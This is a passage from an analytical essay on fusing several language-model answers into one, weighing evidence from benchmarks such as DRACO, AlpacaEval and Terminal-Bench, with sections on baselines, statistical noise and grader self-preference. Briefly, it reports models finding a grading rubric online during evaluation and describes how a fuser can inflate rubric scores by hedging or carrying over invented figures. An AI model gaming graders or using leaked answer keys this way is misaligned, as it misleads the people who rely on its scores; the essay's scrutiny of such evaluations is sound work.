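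Their scores also make the leaderboard a doubtful measure of capability, since both models have only nine billion parameters and beat GPT-4o by about 15 points or more.

Li and colleagues' tests on checkable tasks are a fairer comparison than the 12.6 points. When one model both wrote and fused the answers, accuracy rose by about three points on two benchmarks and hardly at all on the third. The Gemma gains of 1.8 and 2.6 points are about the same size, so self-fusion in this paper doesn't look much more effective on model-graded tasks than on checkable ones. This comparison is still rough, because win rate and accuracy measure different things.

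A gain of one percentage point in accuracy means one more correct answer per hundred questions, while the same gain in win rate means the grader prefers one more answer per hundred to the reference answer, and the earlier answer may already have been good. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions, each covering nine of the ten important points on every question, and each wins half the time. One system then adds the missing point to 20 of its answers and wins all 20. Its win rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of important points it covers rises only from 90% to 92%.

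A win rate can also fail to reflect an improvement. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to talk about "Smooth", "a song by Rob Thomas". Llama 3 correctly described it as a collaboration between Thomas and Santana, and the grader's preference for its answer was 0.00. WizardLM's answer mentioned the song's 12 weeks at the top of the American charts and got 0.99. The fused answer contained both facts and also got 0.99. It was arguably better than either, but WizardLM's score was already close to the maximum.

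### Fusion-of-N against best-of-N

Khairi and colleagues at Cohere compared fusion with selection on the same candidate answers. For open-ended tasks, they used difficult prompts in 11 languages, and GPT-4o graded each answer against one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cohere's Command A fused the candidates, and an in-house reward model picked the answer for best-of-N.

With five candidates from Command A itself, fusion beat best-of-N by an average of 3.8 points. It did better in nine languages, by as much as 9.6 points in English, and worse in Arabic and Chinese. With candidates from the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B, the average advantage was 8.0 points, though some of that probably reflects Command A's greater ability. Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. In four languages tested with different numbers of candidates, two were enough for a gain of about six points, and both methods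 levelled off after seven.

The translations were scored with XCOMET-XL, a model trained to assess translations, which compares them with a reference translation. Fusion scored higher than the best of the five candidates in German, Russian and Chinese, which would be impossible for a method that only selects a candidate. XCOMET-XL does a different task from a chatbot judge, and there is no obvious reason it would give higher scores for headings or extra material, so the result is useful evidence that fusion can improve on its candidates.

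On grade-school maths, by contrast, Best-of-N was more accurate than combining answers in six of seven languages, and by 0.9 points on average over all seven. The reward model had probably been trained on a lot of maths, and there is little to combine when a question has one short answer.

The second part of the study used fused answers as training data. Five models answered 10,000 prompts translated into nine languages. For each prompt, either the reward model picked one of the five answers or Command A fused them. Khairi and colleagues then trained a student model on the results, with some added reasoning problems in the tests on facts and maths.

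| Student and task | Measure | Trained on best-of-N | Trained on fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111B, open-ended | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| 7B, open-ended | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| 111B, translation | XCOMET-XL | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| 7B, translation | XCOMET-XL | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| 111B, geography | Accuracy | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| 111B, maths | Accuracy | 90.5 | 89.2 |

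These students give only one answer, so any gain comes from a change in the model itself. The large student's win rate was 22.8 before training. Training on the five models' answers raised it by about 21 points whichever method was used, and fusion added another 2.5. The small student did slightly worse on open-ended prompts after training on fused answers. Khairi and colleagues nevertheless concluded, in their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, that fusion should replace best-of-N. That seems too strong for maths and for small students.

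Fusion's advantage over selection also shrank when all the candidates came from one model. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, fusing answers from all five models gave a win rate of 65.4, compared with 61.0 for selection. With five answers from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the figures were 59.0 and 58.9. This is not a general rule, because fusion had a clear advantage in the test with Command A's own candidates. Khairi and colleagues generated their training data at a low temperature, which may have made DeepSeek's five answers too similar for fusion to add anything.

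Khairi and colleagues' best evidence that fusion combines the models' knowledge comes from the geography questions, which have an answer key, so the scores don't depend on a grader's opinion of style. On the training questions, the five models were each right between 41% and 49% of the time. Best-of-N was right 50% of the time and the fused answers 59%, even though the fuser, Command A, was the weakest of the five models alone. The paper doesn't report a majority vote, which might have captured some of the same gain.

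### OpenRouter's test

OpenRouter's 6.7-point gain is more recent and comes from a much stronger model on harder tasks. OpenRouter ran the test itself, on a product it was launching. The tasks come from *DRACO*, which Perplexity, which also has a research product, built from its users' requests.

Perplexity's researchers sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 that had led to a thumbs-down or an unhappy reply. A language model removed personal details and usually made the requests broader. For example, a question about executive pay at Google became one about Google, Meta and Apple. The researchers filtered the results down to 100 tasks in ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. Twenty-six experts wrote the rubrics. If Perplexity's own system scored above 90% on a task, the task went back to its expert for revision. About 45% of the tasks were sent back this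 way.

| Part of the rubric | Criteria per task | Of which penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 0.4 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Citations | 4.8 | 0.9 |

In OpenRouter's set-up, each model in a panel researches the task by itself with web search, a tool for reading web pages and a command line. Another model compares their reports, and a writer model produces the final report. Models working alone had the same three tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded every report three times, and Thomas gives the average. The original benchmark used Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, so these scores aren't comparable with Perplexity's.

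In early runs, the models found the grading rubric online while searching, which Thomas considers accidental. OpenRouter blocked the sites that hosted it and reports only results from after the block. The leak would have mattered more than usual in this test because a panel of two has two chances to find the rubric. The block fixes the obvious problem, but the models could still have found copies on other sites.

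| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, fused | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fused | 68.3 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, fused | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8 twice, fused | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, fused | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.4 |

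Opus 4.8 wrote all the fused reports. The two Fable 5 scores cover only 93 tasks, because content filters blocked the other seven. In an earlier version of OpenRouter's post, which used Opus 4.7 instead of 4.8, a fused pair also scored higher than every frontier model alone.

Pairing Opus with GPT-5.5 gained 8.8 points over Opus alone, and pairing Opus with itself gained 6.7. So about three quarters of the improvement didn't require a second model. Thomas credits both the fusing step and the different searches and sources in the two runs. The grader comes from a different company than the fuser, so Opus did not grade its own answers (a section below covers self-preference).

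The baseline may be too low. Thomas acknowledges that Opus might have scored higher alone with a larger budget of tool calls. The post doesn't give the size of the budget or explain how it applied to panels. If each run had its own budget, the fused report drew on up to twice as much research as the single one. A third-party leaderboard for *DRACO* lists Opus 4.8 alone at 80.4 in Anthropic's own test, which allowed about a million tokens per task and used Opus 4.6 as grader. We can't tell how much of the 21.6-point difference comes from the budget or the grader.

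Thomas mentions shifts of 10 to 25 points between graders. In *DRACO*'s own results, the most generous and the harshest of three graders differ by 16.6 to 27.4 points on the same system. A shift of that size would not affect the comparison between single and fused reports if it were equal for both, but it may not be, since the gaps between systems in those results also depended on the grader. OpenRouter checked its grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6, after Gemini 3.1 Pro had done badly on the benchmark itself, and was satisfied. Thomas gives no scores from that check, though the self-fusion gain under a second grader would have been the most useful number in the post.

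TrustedRouter, a competitor, repeated part of the test a few days later in *New SOTA* (2026), using the same tasks and grader with one grading pass. Its scores for single models were within 3.6 points of OpenRouter's, with Opus 4.8 at 60.7 and GPT-5.5 at 63.0. It didn't repeat the self-fusion run, but it compared two fusers on the same reports from five models. The fused report scored 70.6 when Opus wrote it and 62.2 when GPT-5.5 did.

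GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower when given five research reports than when it did the research alone, so access to more material isn't enough to improve the score. Opus may be much better at combining reports, or it may write final reports in a way that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores especially highly. Having Opus rewrite one of its own reports would help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on Qwen, and rewriting a single candidate accounted for nearly a third of its gain. Neither company reports such a run.

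### What a grader rewards in a fused answer

A rubric like those in *DRACO* is mostly a list of things a good report should contain, so combining two reports is a direct way to raise the score. If all criteria had equal weight and two runs of Opus each met 58.8% of them independently, a report with everything from both would meet 83%. Real runs overlap much more, since the same model tends to miss the same things. But to gain 6.7 points, the fused report need only meet about one in six of the criteria that a single run misses.

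Thomas argues that the penalties make it hard to score well by being verbose, because a model loses points for confidently making false claims. The rubrics only partly support this. Each task has about four penalties on average, of which only 0.4 concern factual accuracy, and a penalty applies only to an error that the experts thought of in advance. If a fuser carries over a correct figure and an invented one, it will often gain points for the first and lose none for the second.

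Fusers can also gain by hedging. Suppose one run estimates a market at $4 billion, the other estimates $6 billion, and the rubric requires $4 billion. A lenient grader may give credit to a fused report that gives a range of $4–6 billion or mentions both estimates. On a checkable task, the fuser would have to give one number. Hedging can be legitimate, since readers should know when good sources disagree, but it is a trick when the fuser could have found out which figure was right.

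Length by itself seems to matter less on *DRACO* than in AlpacaEval's raw scores. OpenAI's o3 system produced about 25,000 tokens per task and scored 52.1, while Opus 4.6 produced about 8,000 and scored 59.8. But these are different systems, so the comparison doesn't show how one system's score would change if it wrote more. *DRACO* doesn't adjust for length, but some other benchmarks now do, including HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations for which Anthropic reports length-adjusted rubric scores.

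Presentation makes up about 14% of the criteria on *DRACO*, and systems generally score highest on it. Opus 4.6 scored 73.8 on presentation and 57.9 on factual accuracy. A tidier report deserves some credit, but it can still rest on weak evidence. *DREAM* (2026) examined three open-source research systems and described their reports as informative and well written but poorly supported. Two of the three scored close to zero for citations because they rarely tied a claim to a particular source.

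Whether more breadth improves an answer depends on the request. The *DRACO* leaderboard quotes one of the benchmark's tasks, which is to compare industrial mega-farms in Ukraine, Brazil, Saudi Arabia's overseas holdings and China. One run might find good sources on the Brazilian soy plantations and another on Chinese pork, and a report with both would be better. Another task is to find out who designed three treehouses at Longwood Gardens in 2008. A second run helps there only if it finds the right name or exposes a wrong one, and a longer account of the treehouses would make the name harder to find.

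Broader answers can also be less accurate. In Perplexity's tests, its system wrote about 60% more with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6 and scored 7.1 points higher on breadth and depth, but 5.0 points lower on factual accuracy. The models differ in other ways, so the extra length may not be the cause. An overall score hides opposite changes like these. Thomas gives only overall scores, so we don't know whether the 6.7-point gain came from more correct facts, a wider range of topics or better presentation.

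Even a real gain in correct facts may not produce more usable reports. On a legal benchmark also graded by a model with rubrics, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 met 89% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 9.6% of tasks. A lawyer who has to fix one serious omission in every document may save little time if the average rises to 92%. The same three-point gain would help someone collecting background on a new subject, because each additional correct fact is useful by itself.

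## Extra computation, choice of baseline and noise

The size of the gain from fusing answers depends on the baseline. In the LLM Council study, Wu and colleagues compared their fused answers with several baselines, using the same 100 tasks and the same grader. The fused answers beat one baseline by 20.8 points and another by 0.5.

### Six baselines

| Baseline for the fused answer | What the difference measures |
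|---|---|
| One sample from the model | The whole effect of the extra calls, whatever its cause |
| The best single model that wrote a candidate | Whether the other models were worth paying for |
| A majority vote on the same candidates | What the fuser adds to simple agreement |
| One longer run with the same token or tool budget | Whether several attempts are a better use of the budget than one long one |
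| The fuser answering alone | What the candidates add to the fuser's own ability |
| The fuser revising one draft | What the other candidates add to a rewrite |

When a model fuses its own answers, three baselines are the same, provided the settings match: one sample, the best single model and the fuser alone. Self-fusion therefore avoids the most misleading comparison, in which a strong fuser rewrites weak candidates and the improvement looks like a benefit of combining them. It still needs to be compared with a longer run and with a rewrite of one draft, and OpenRouter reported neither comparison for its 6.7-point gain. These two baselines matter more for research reports than for maths, because majority voting doesn't work on reports.

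Two arms with the same limits can still use different amounts of tokens and time. Farmanfarmaian gave the fuser and the fresh attempt the same cap on output. On problems where all four candidates were wrong, the fuser read about 18,700 tokens and the fresh attempt read 218. The fresh attempt wrote so much more that it took a median of 56 seconds, against 14 for the fuser, but the fuser still used more tokens in total. These figures exclude the tokens and time used to produce the candidates.

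Farmanfarmaian also gave the fuser four solutions to unrelated problems, and its accuracy fell 16 points below that of a fresh attempt. Its accuracy was only 4.5 points higher with wrong solutions to the right problem than with the unrelated ones, a difference compatible with zero, so much of the harm may come from filling the prompt with long solutions of any kind. Where at least two candidates were right, the fuser did about as well with only the candidates' final answers as with their full solutions, once the scoring used the last answer in each response. In those cases it was probably relying on agreement among the candidates, which a vote can use without another model call.

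### The LLM Council study

In Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answered each *DRACO* task without web search. Grok 4.6 then fused their answers in two calls, first as an analyst that took notes and then as a writer that saw only the question and those notes. The researchers call this system the Council. They also tested direct fusion, in which Grok read the three answers and wrote the final one in a single call.

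| System | Score | Output tokens per task, all calls | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 70.98 | 70,413 | 4,746 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.52 | 24,035 | 5,333 |
| Direct fusion | 69.12 | 52,584 | 4,101 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 | 8,266 | 2,277 |

The Council beat Grok alone by 20.79 points, with a 95% interval from 15.12 to 28.88. Most of this gain came from having the candidates, because direct fusion gained 18.92 points and its fusing call produced only slightly more output than Grok did alone. But the candidates came from models that each scored above 62 alone. Grok's answers were also only about half as long as the fused ones, which put them at a disadvantage on a rubric with about 39 criteria per task.

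The fairer baseline is Claude Opus 5, the best of the three models that wrote candidate answers. The Council scored 0.47 points higher, which is consistent with no gain, and each system won 49 tasks, with two ties. The Council used nearly three times as many output tokens as Claude Opus 5, and its other four calls would have brought no measurable gain to someone who already had access to that model.

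Wu and colleagues also counted which points remained after fusion. They treated a rubric criterion as covered if the grader gave it at least 3 out of 4, and left out the penalties.

| Candidates that covered the criterion | Number of criteria | Covered by the Council | Covered by direct fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
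| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

By these counts, an average candidate covered 60% of the criteria and the Council covered 65.5%, while an answer that kept everything from all three candidates would have covered 73.5%. The Council captured about two fifths of the available gain. It lost 302 criteria that at least one candidate had covered, two thirds of which appeared in only one candidate. It added 21 that no candidate had covered.

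Picking the highest-scoring candidate for each task would have given 72.35, or 1.36 points more than the Council. No real selector could do this, because it requires the final scores, and taking the highest of three noisy scores also overstates quality. Even this inflated figure is less than two points above Claude's score.

A second grader, GLM-5.3 Flash, marked the answers to 30 of the tasks. It scored the Council 0.33 points higher than Claude, while the main grader, DeepSeek Flash, scored it 0.09 points higher on the same tasks. The intervals for both differences included zero. The graders rated the same system higher on only 60% of the tasks, as one might expect when the systems are nearly equal. Both scored the Council about 26 points higher than Grok alone.

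The comparison between the two ways of fusing is less secure. The Council led direct fusion by 1.87 points (interval 0.33 to 3.48), which seems to show that the analyst helps, but the researchers ran direct fusion three days later, and the service returned two different version labels for Grok. All the Council's answers carried one label, while direct fusion's answers carried it on only 68 tasks. On those 68, direct fusion led by 1.69 points (interval 0.62 to 2.80), with 43 wins to the Council's 20.

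On the other 32 tasks, then, the Council led by about 9.4 points and won 29. The analyst alone can hardly explain such a difference between two sets of tasks. A change in Grok, or in something else that varied with the label, seems more likely. Wu and colleagues caution that they chose this subset after the fact and that a label doesn't show whether the model itself changed. But the reversal leaves little reason to believe the analyst improves scores, especially since the Council's two fusing calls produced three times as much output as direct fusion's single call.

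Because the study mixes four models, it doesn't show how much a model gains from fusing its own answers. It does suggest that self-fusion might lose useful points. A second run of the same model is useful for the points the first run missed, but Grok dropped about half of the points that only one candidate had made. A model might be better at keeping its own points, but the study didn't test that.

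### One longer run with the same budget

Researchers who try to match budgets may count calls, tokens, money or time, and the choice can decide the result.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared methods given the same allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions have known answers and require chaining several facts. One method gave the whole allowance to a single run. Another divided it among several independent runs, and a selector then picked the best answer. The figures are average accuracies for four models on two benchmarks.

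| Limit on thinking tokens | One run | Several runs and a selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

The single run was well ahead when tokens were scarce, and the two arms were about equal at 10,000. But these were limits, and the models didn't have to reach them. The single run stopped improving early and used far fewer tokens than the alternatives for the same accuracy. The last row therefore doesn't show how the model would have done if it had actually reasoned for 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, did slightly better with several runs on one benchmark at that limit, by 71.9 to 69.2, but the intervals overlapped.

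Studies differ on whether revising an answer beats making independent attempts. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared up to eight independent solutions with a chain in which the model kept revising its previous solution. Independent solutions did better on competition maths, where a vote picked the answer, and on programming, where tests picked it. Voting over the solutions in the chain didn't close the gap. Longer prompts didn't explain the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash almost unchanged.

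The main cause seems to be that a model explores less after seeing an earlier solution. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 147 twice in a row, in nearly the same words, when the right answer was 735. Models also thought for much less time when revising. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, so the revising arm used fewer tokens.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave revision and voting the same token budget and found the opposite. Revision beat a vote among independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems with six rounds of revision and 30.0% with a vote among six attempts.

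Their limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains much of this. An independent attempt that reaches the limit may have no answer to contribute, whereas a revising model can continue from its unfinished work. In Venkatraman and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 43.9% on the same competition with single answers. Six votes from a model nearly 60 times larger would be unlikely to do worse unless something was cutting its attempts short. A fuser would have the same unfair advantage over a single run that was cut off before it finished.

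For tasks with many dependent steps, longer reasoning can be better than more samples. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test in which a Gemma 3 model without reasoning sampled enough answers to use as many tokens as it did with reasoning. A majority vote over these answers improved its results slightly, while reasoning improved them substantially.

All these experiments used votes or selectors, and fusion may use extra computation better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that self-fusion beat both single answers and majority votes on four sets of competition problems. One of the three models was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which already reasons at length before answering, so its ordinary reasoning had not captured all the available gain. A deliberately longer run might still have matched the fused answers.

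A fair comparison also needs equal training budgets. In *SPIRAL*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to solve maths problems in a single attempt, and another copy, with the same training budget, to write several solutions and fuse them, rewarding only the fused answer. When both could sample and fuse solutions at test time, the second copy scored up to 15% higher. If the budgets had differed, the advantage might have come from extra maths training.

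### A paired test of the LiteLLM result

LiteLLM offers a gateway that lets software call many models. Its *Model Fusion* reports a test on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents complete technical jobs on a command line. Claude Fable 5 alone solved nine of them. When Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all proposed work at each turn and Fable 5 combined their proposals, the system solved 14.

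Both arms attempted the same tasks, so we can compare them task by task.

| | Fable 5 alone solved it | Fable 5 alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion solved it | 8 | 6 |
| Fusion failed | 1 | 6 |

The 14 tasks on which both succeeded or both failed tell us nothing about which arm is better. The evidence is in the other seven, which fusion won by six to one. If fusion made no difference, each of these would be like a coin toss. This is the idea behind McNemar's test. With *n* tasks on which the arms differ, and *m* of them won by the arm that won fewer, the exact two-sided p-value is

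$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-n}\right)$$

For *n* = 7 and *m* = 1, this is 2 × (1 + 7)/128, or 0.125. Seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, one time in eight, so the 24-point increase in the solve rate could be due to luck. The exact test is conservative with so few tasks. A common adjustment called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.07. With one loss, Fusion would have needed eight wins for an exact value below 0.05.

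Fusion may still have helped. Five extra tasks is still the best estimate, and LiteLLM itself calls the result directional. But three of the seven results depended on time limits. Fable 5 alone ran out of time on two tasks that fusion solved, and fusion ran out of time on the one it lost. Without these three, fusion has four wins and no losses, which also gives p = 0.125.

Time limits and hardware affect scores on agentic coding benchmarks. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by six points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. The time, processors and memory for each Terminal-Bench task have since been recalibrated, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than 3.0.

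LiteLLM also didn't run Opus 5 or Kimi K3 alone as a baseline, so either might have solved as many tasks as the fused system. Fusion cost 36% more in total but less per solved task ($6.55 against $7.46), and its median turn took 30 seconds instead of six.

The same calculation weakens Farmanfarmaian's finding that voting did better than fusion when at least two of four candidates were right. The two methods differed on only 14 problems, and voting won ten of them, which gives a p-value of 0.18.

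A low p-value can accompany a very small gain. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares majority voting with a new way of combining sampled solutions. On 92 questions, only one of the two methods was right, the new method on 63 and majority voting on 29. That split gives a p-value of about 0.0005, but the interval for the average improvement runs only from 0.14 to 1.15 percentage points.

Pairing, or testing both systems on the same tasks, matters because some tasks are hard for every system. In the Council study, scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points across tasks. If Wu and colleagues had tested the Council and Claude on two separate sets of 100 tasks, the interval for a difference of 0.47 would have run from about −5.8 to 6.7. Using the same tasks narrowed it to −0.69 to 1.61. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a paired test typically needs less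 than half as many questions as an unpaired one, based on 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard.

### Noise from tasks, runs and graders

Using the same tasks in both arms doesn't remove all the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of it. Data noise comes from having a limited set of questions, since another set might have favored the other system. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. The variances add up:

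$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Averaging several runs of each system reduces only the prediction noise, but that is usually most of the noise when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, typical models must differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable with one answer per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points with averaging.

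Wang also gives a rule of thumb for a paired comparison of single answers, in which the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the accuracy and *N* the number of questions. For a competition with 30 problems and an accuracy of 50%, that is about 9 points, so a difference has to reach about 18 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise. Many published gains on AIME are smaller and are convincing only if the researchers averaged over many runs or saw the same gain on several competitions.

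Agents vary from run to run as well. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and it still varied at a temperature of zero. Someone who compares the best of several fused runs with a single ordinary run could report a gain of several points with no real improvement.

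OpenRouter's 6.7-point gain is probably too large to be only noise of this kind. Wu and colleagues used the same 100 *DRACO* tasks to compare the Council with each of the three models that wrote its candidates, and their paired intervals extended less than two points either side of the Council's leads. Runs that search the web are less repeatable than runs that answer from memory, so OpenRouter's interval would be wider, but it would have to be more than three times as wide to include zero.

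Graders also add noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. This flip rate was above 20% for 28% of the questions and reached 56% for one. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for one grader and 7.9% for the other.

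These figures are close to a worst case. Yagubyan used only 29 questions and chose pairs of similar quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random, so some of the flips must reflect position bias rather than chance.

Larger tests in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found unstable verdicts. Three open models each graded chatbot conversations three times. Their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its alpha was higher, at 0.79, when it only had to say whether a summary was consistent with its source. On this task, taking the majority of three verdicts brought all the graders one to three points closer to human labels, while turning off random sampling made them slightly worse.

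Unstable verdicts matter less for a benchmark's total than for a single answer, because random flips in opposite directions partly cancel. At a flip rate of 13.6%, grader noise gives a win rate a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points on 100 questions and about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, saw this on real leaderboards, with ten repeats at a temperature of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between repeats, yet the set of top models was the same every time. Neighbouring models were hard to separate mainly because the number of questions was limited. Stability varied greatly among graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while two Claude Sonnet models changed so many that the top three or top five models in their rankings differed in about half of the comparisons between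 repeats.

With a rubric, random grading errors average out over even more verdicts. *DRACO* has 3,934 criteria, so if a grader got a random 10% of them wrong and all had equal weight, the total score would typically move by only about half a point. This fits the spread of 0.3 points that *DRACO* reports over five gradings of the same answers. OpenRouter graded each report three times, which reduces this noise further. But repeated grading can't correct a consistent bias. If the grader favors fused reports every time, the average of three gradings will be as inflated as a single one.

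## Shared preferences and shared errors between models

A second grading model can't correct a bias that it shares with the first. Models often share biases because developers train them on much of the same web text, tune them towards similar ideas of a helpful answer, and sometimes train one model on another's output (distillation). Two models can therefore have a common prior, meaning that they lean towards the same facts, phrases and layouts before either has read the answer it has to grade.

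*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. People also find some wrong options tempting, so shared training doesn't explain all of this agreement.

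Related models agreed more often on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, it was only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company, but rose about 5.5 points with each additional standard deviation of accuracy in either model. Choosing a strong grader from a different company therefore leaves much of this agreement in place.

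### Self-preference and deserved preference

A grader has self-preference if it scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A model that prefers its own answer may simply be right, so any measure of self-preference needs a second opinion on quality. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. For a judge that wrote one of the two answers, they define

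$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people pick other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other one. The difference between these rates gives a bias score of 0.520, the highest of eight models. A judge that agreed with people equally often in both cases would score 0. The score probably exaggerates GPT-4's bias. People preferred its answer in 88% of the pairs, so many of the other 12% may have been close calls, and an unbiased but imperfect judge would also get a larger share of those wrong.

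Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract a gold judgement instead. Suppose judge A compares its own answer with another model's. Let δ be the true difference in quality, *b<sub>A</sub>* the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ the function that turns a difference into a probability of winning, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Averaged over all questions *x*, the DBG score is

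$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

The first term is the win rate that A gives itself, and the second is the win rate an unbiased judge would give it. Chen and colleagues estimate the second from the combined verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the combined verdicts gave them 54.5%. Qwen had therefore underrated itself by 2.2 points, although a comparison with Llama's rating of 50.0% alone would have suggested self-preference. Small models did much worse. Against the same opponent, the DBG score was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion.

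The gold judgement works only if the three models' biases roughly cancel out. If these models share the tested model's preferences, the subtraction removes the shared bias, and the DBG score measures only the bias peculiar to the tested model. Chen and colleagues compared the gold verdicts with human ones on 100 questions. The overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but the individual verdicts matched on only 74 questions.

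They also trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model on the same set of conversations. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' tuned versions. One explanation is that the two models' preferences had converged. In that case, each would appear fairer to the other's answers without being a more independent grader.

A judge can also favor its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured. Some remained, for example on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a right one,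 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

This is reassuring about favoritism but not about grading, because a grader that prefers wrong answers regardless of who wrote them still produces wrong scores. Reasoning before the verdict may not fix this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends it as a way to reduce harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, they found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models became more biased.

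Current models still prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names hidden. Models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B.

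Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them first, so most of that preference matched the panel's. The Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers near the top, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so these figures compare each model's ranking of its own answers with other models' rankings, not with the answers' medical quality.

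Models can still favor their own answers when they grade with rubrics. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with rubrics. Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was worse for criteria that describe faults, which is relevant to benchmarks with penalties, such as *DRACO*. It was smaller when criteria were easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

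### Why familiar text scores well

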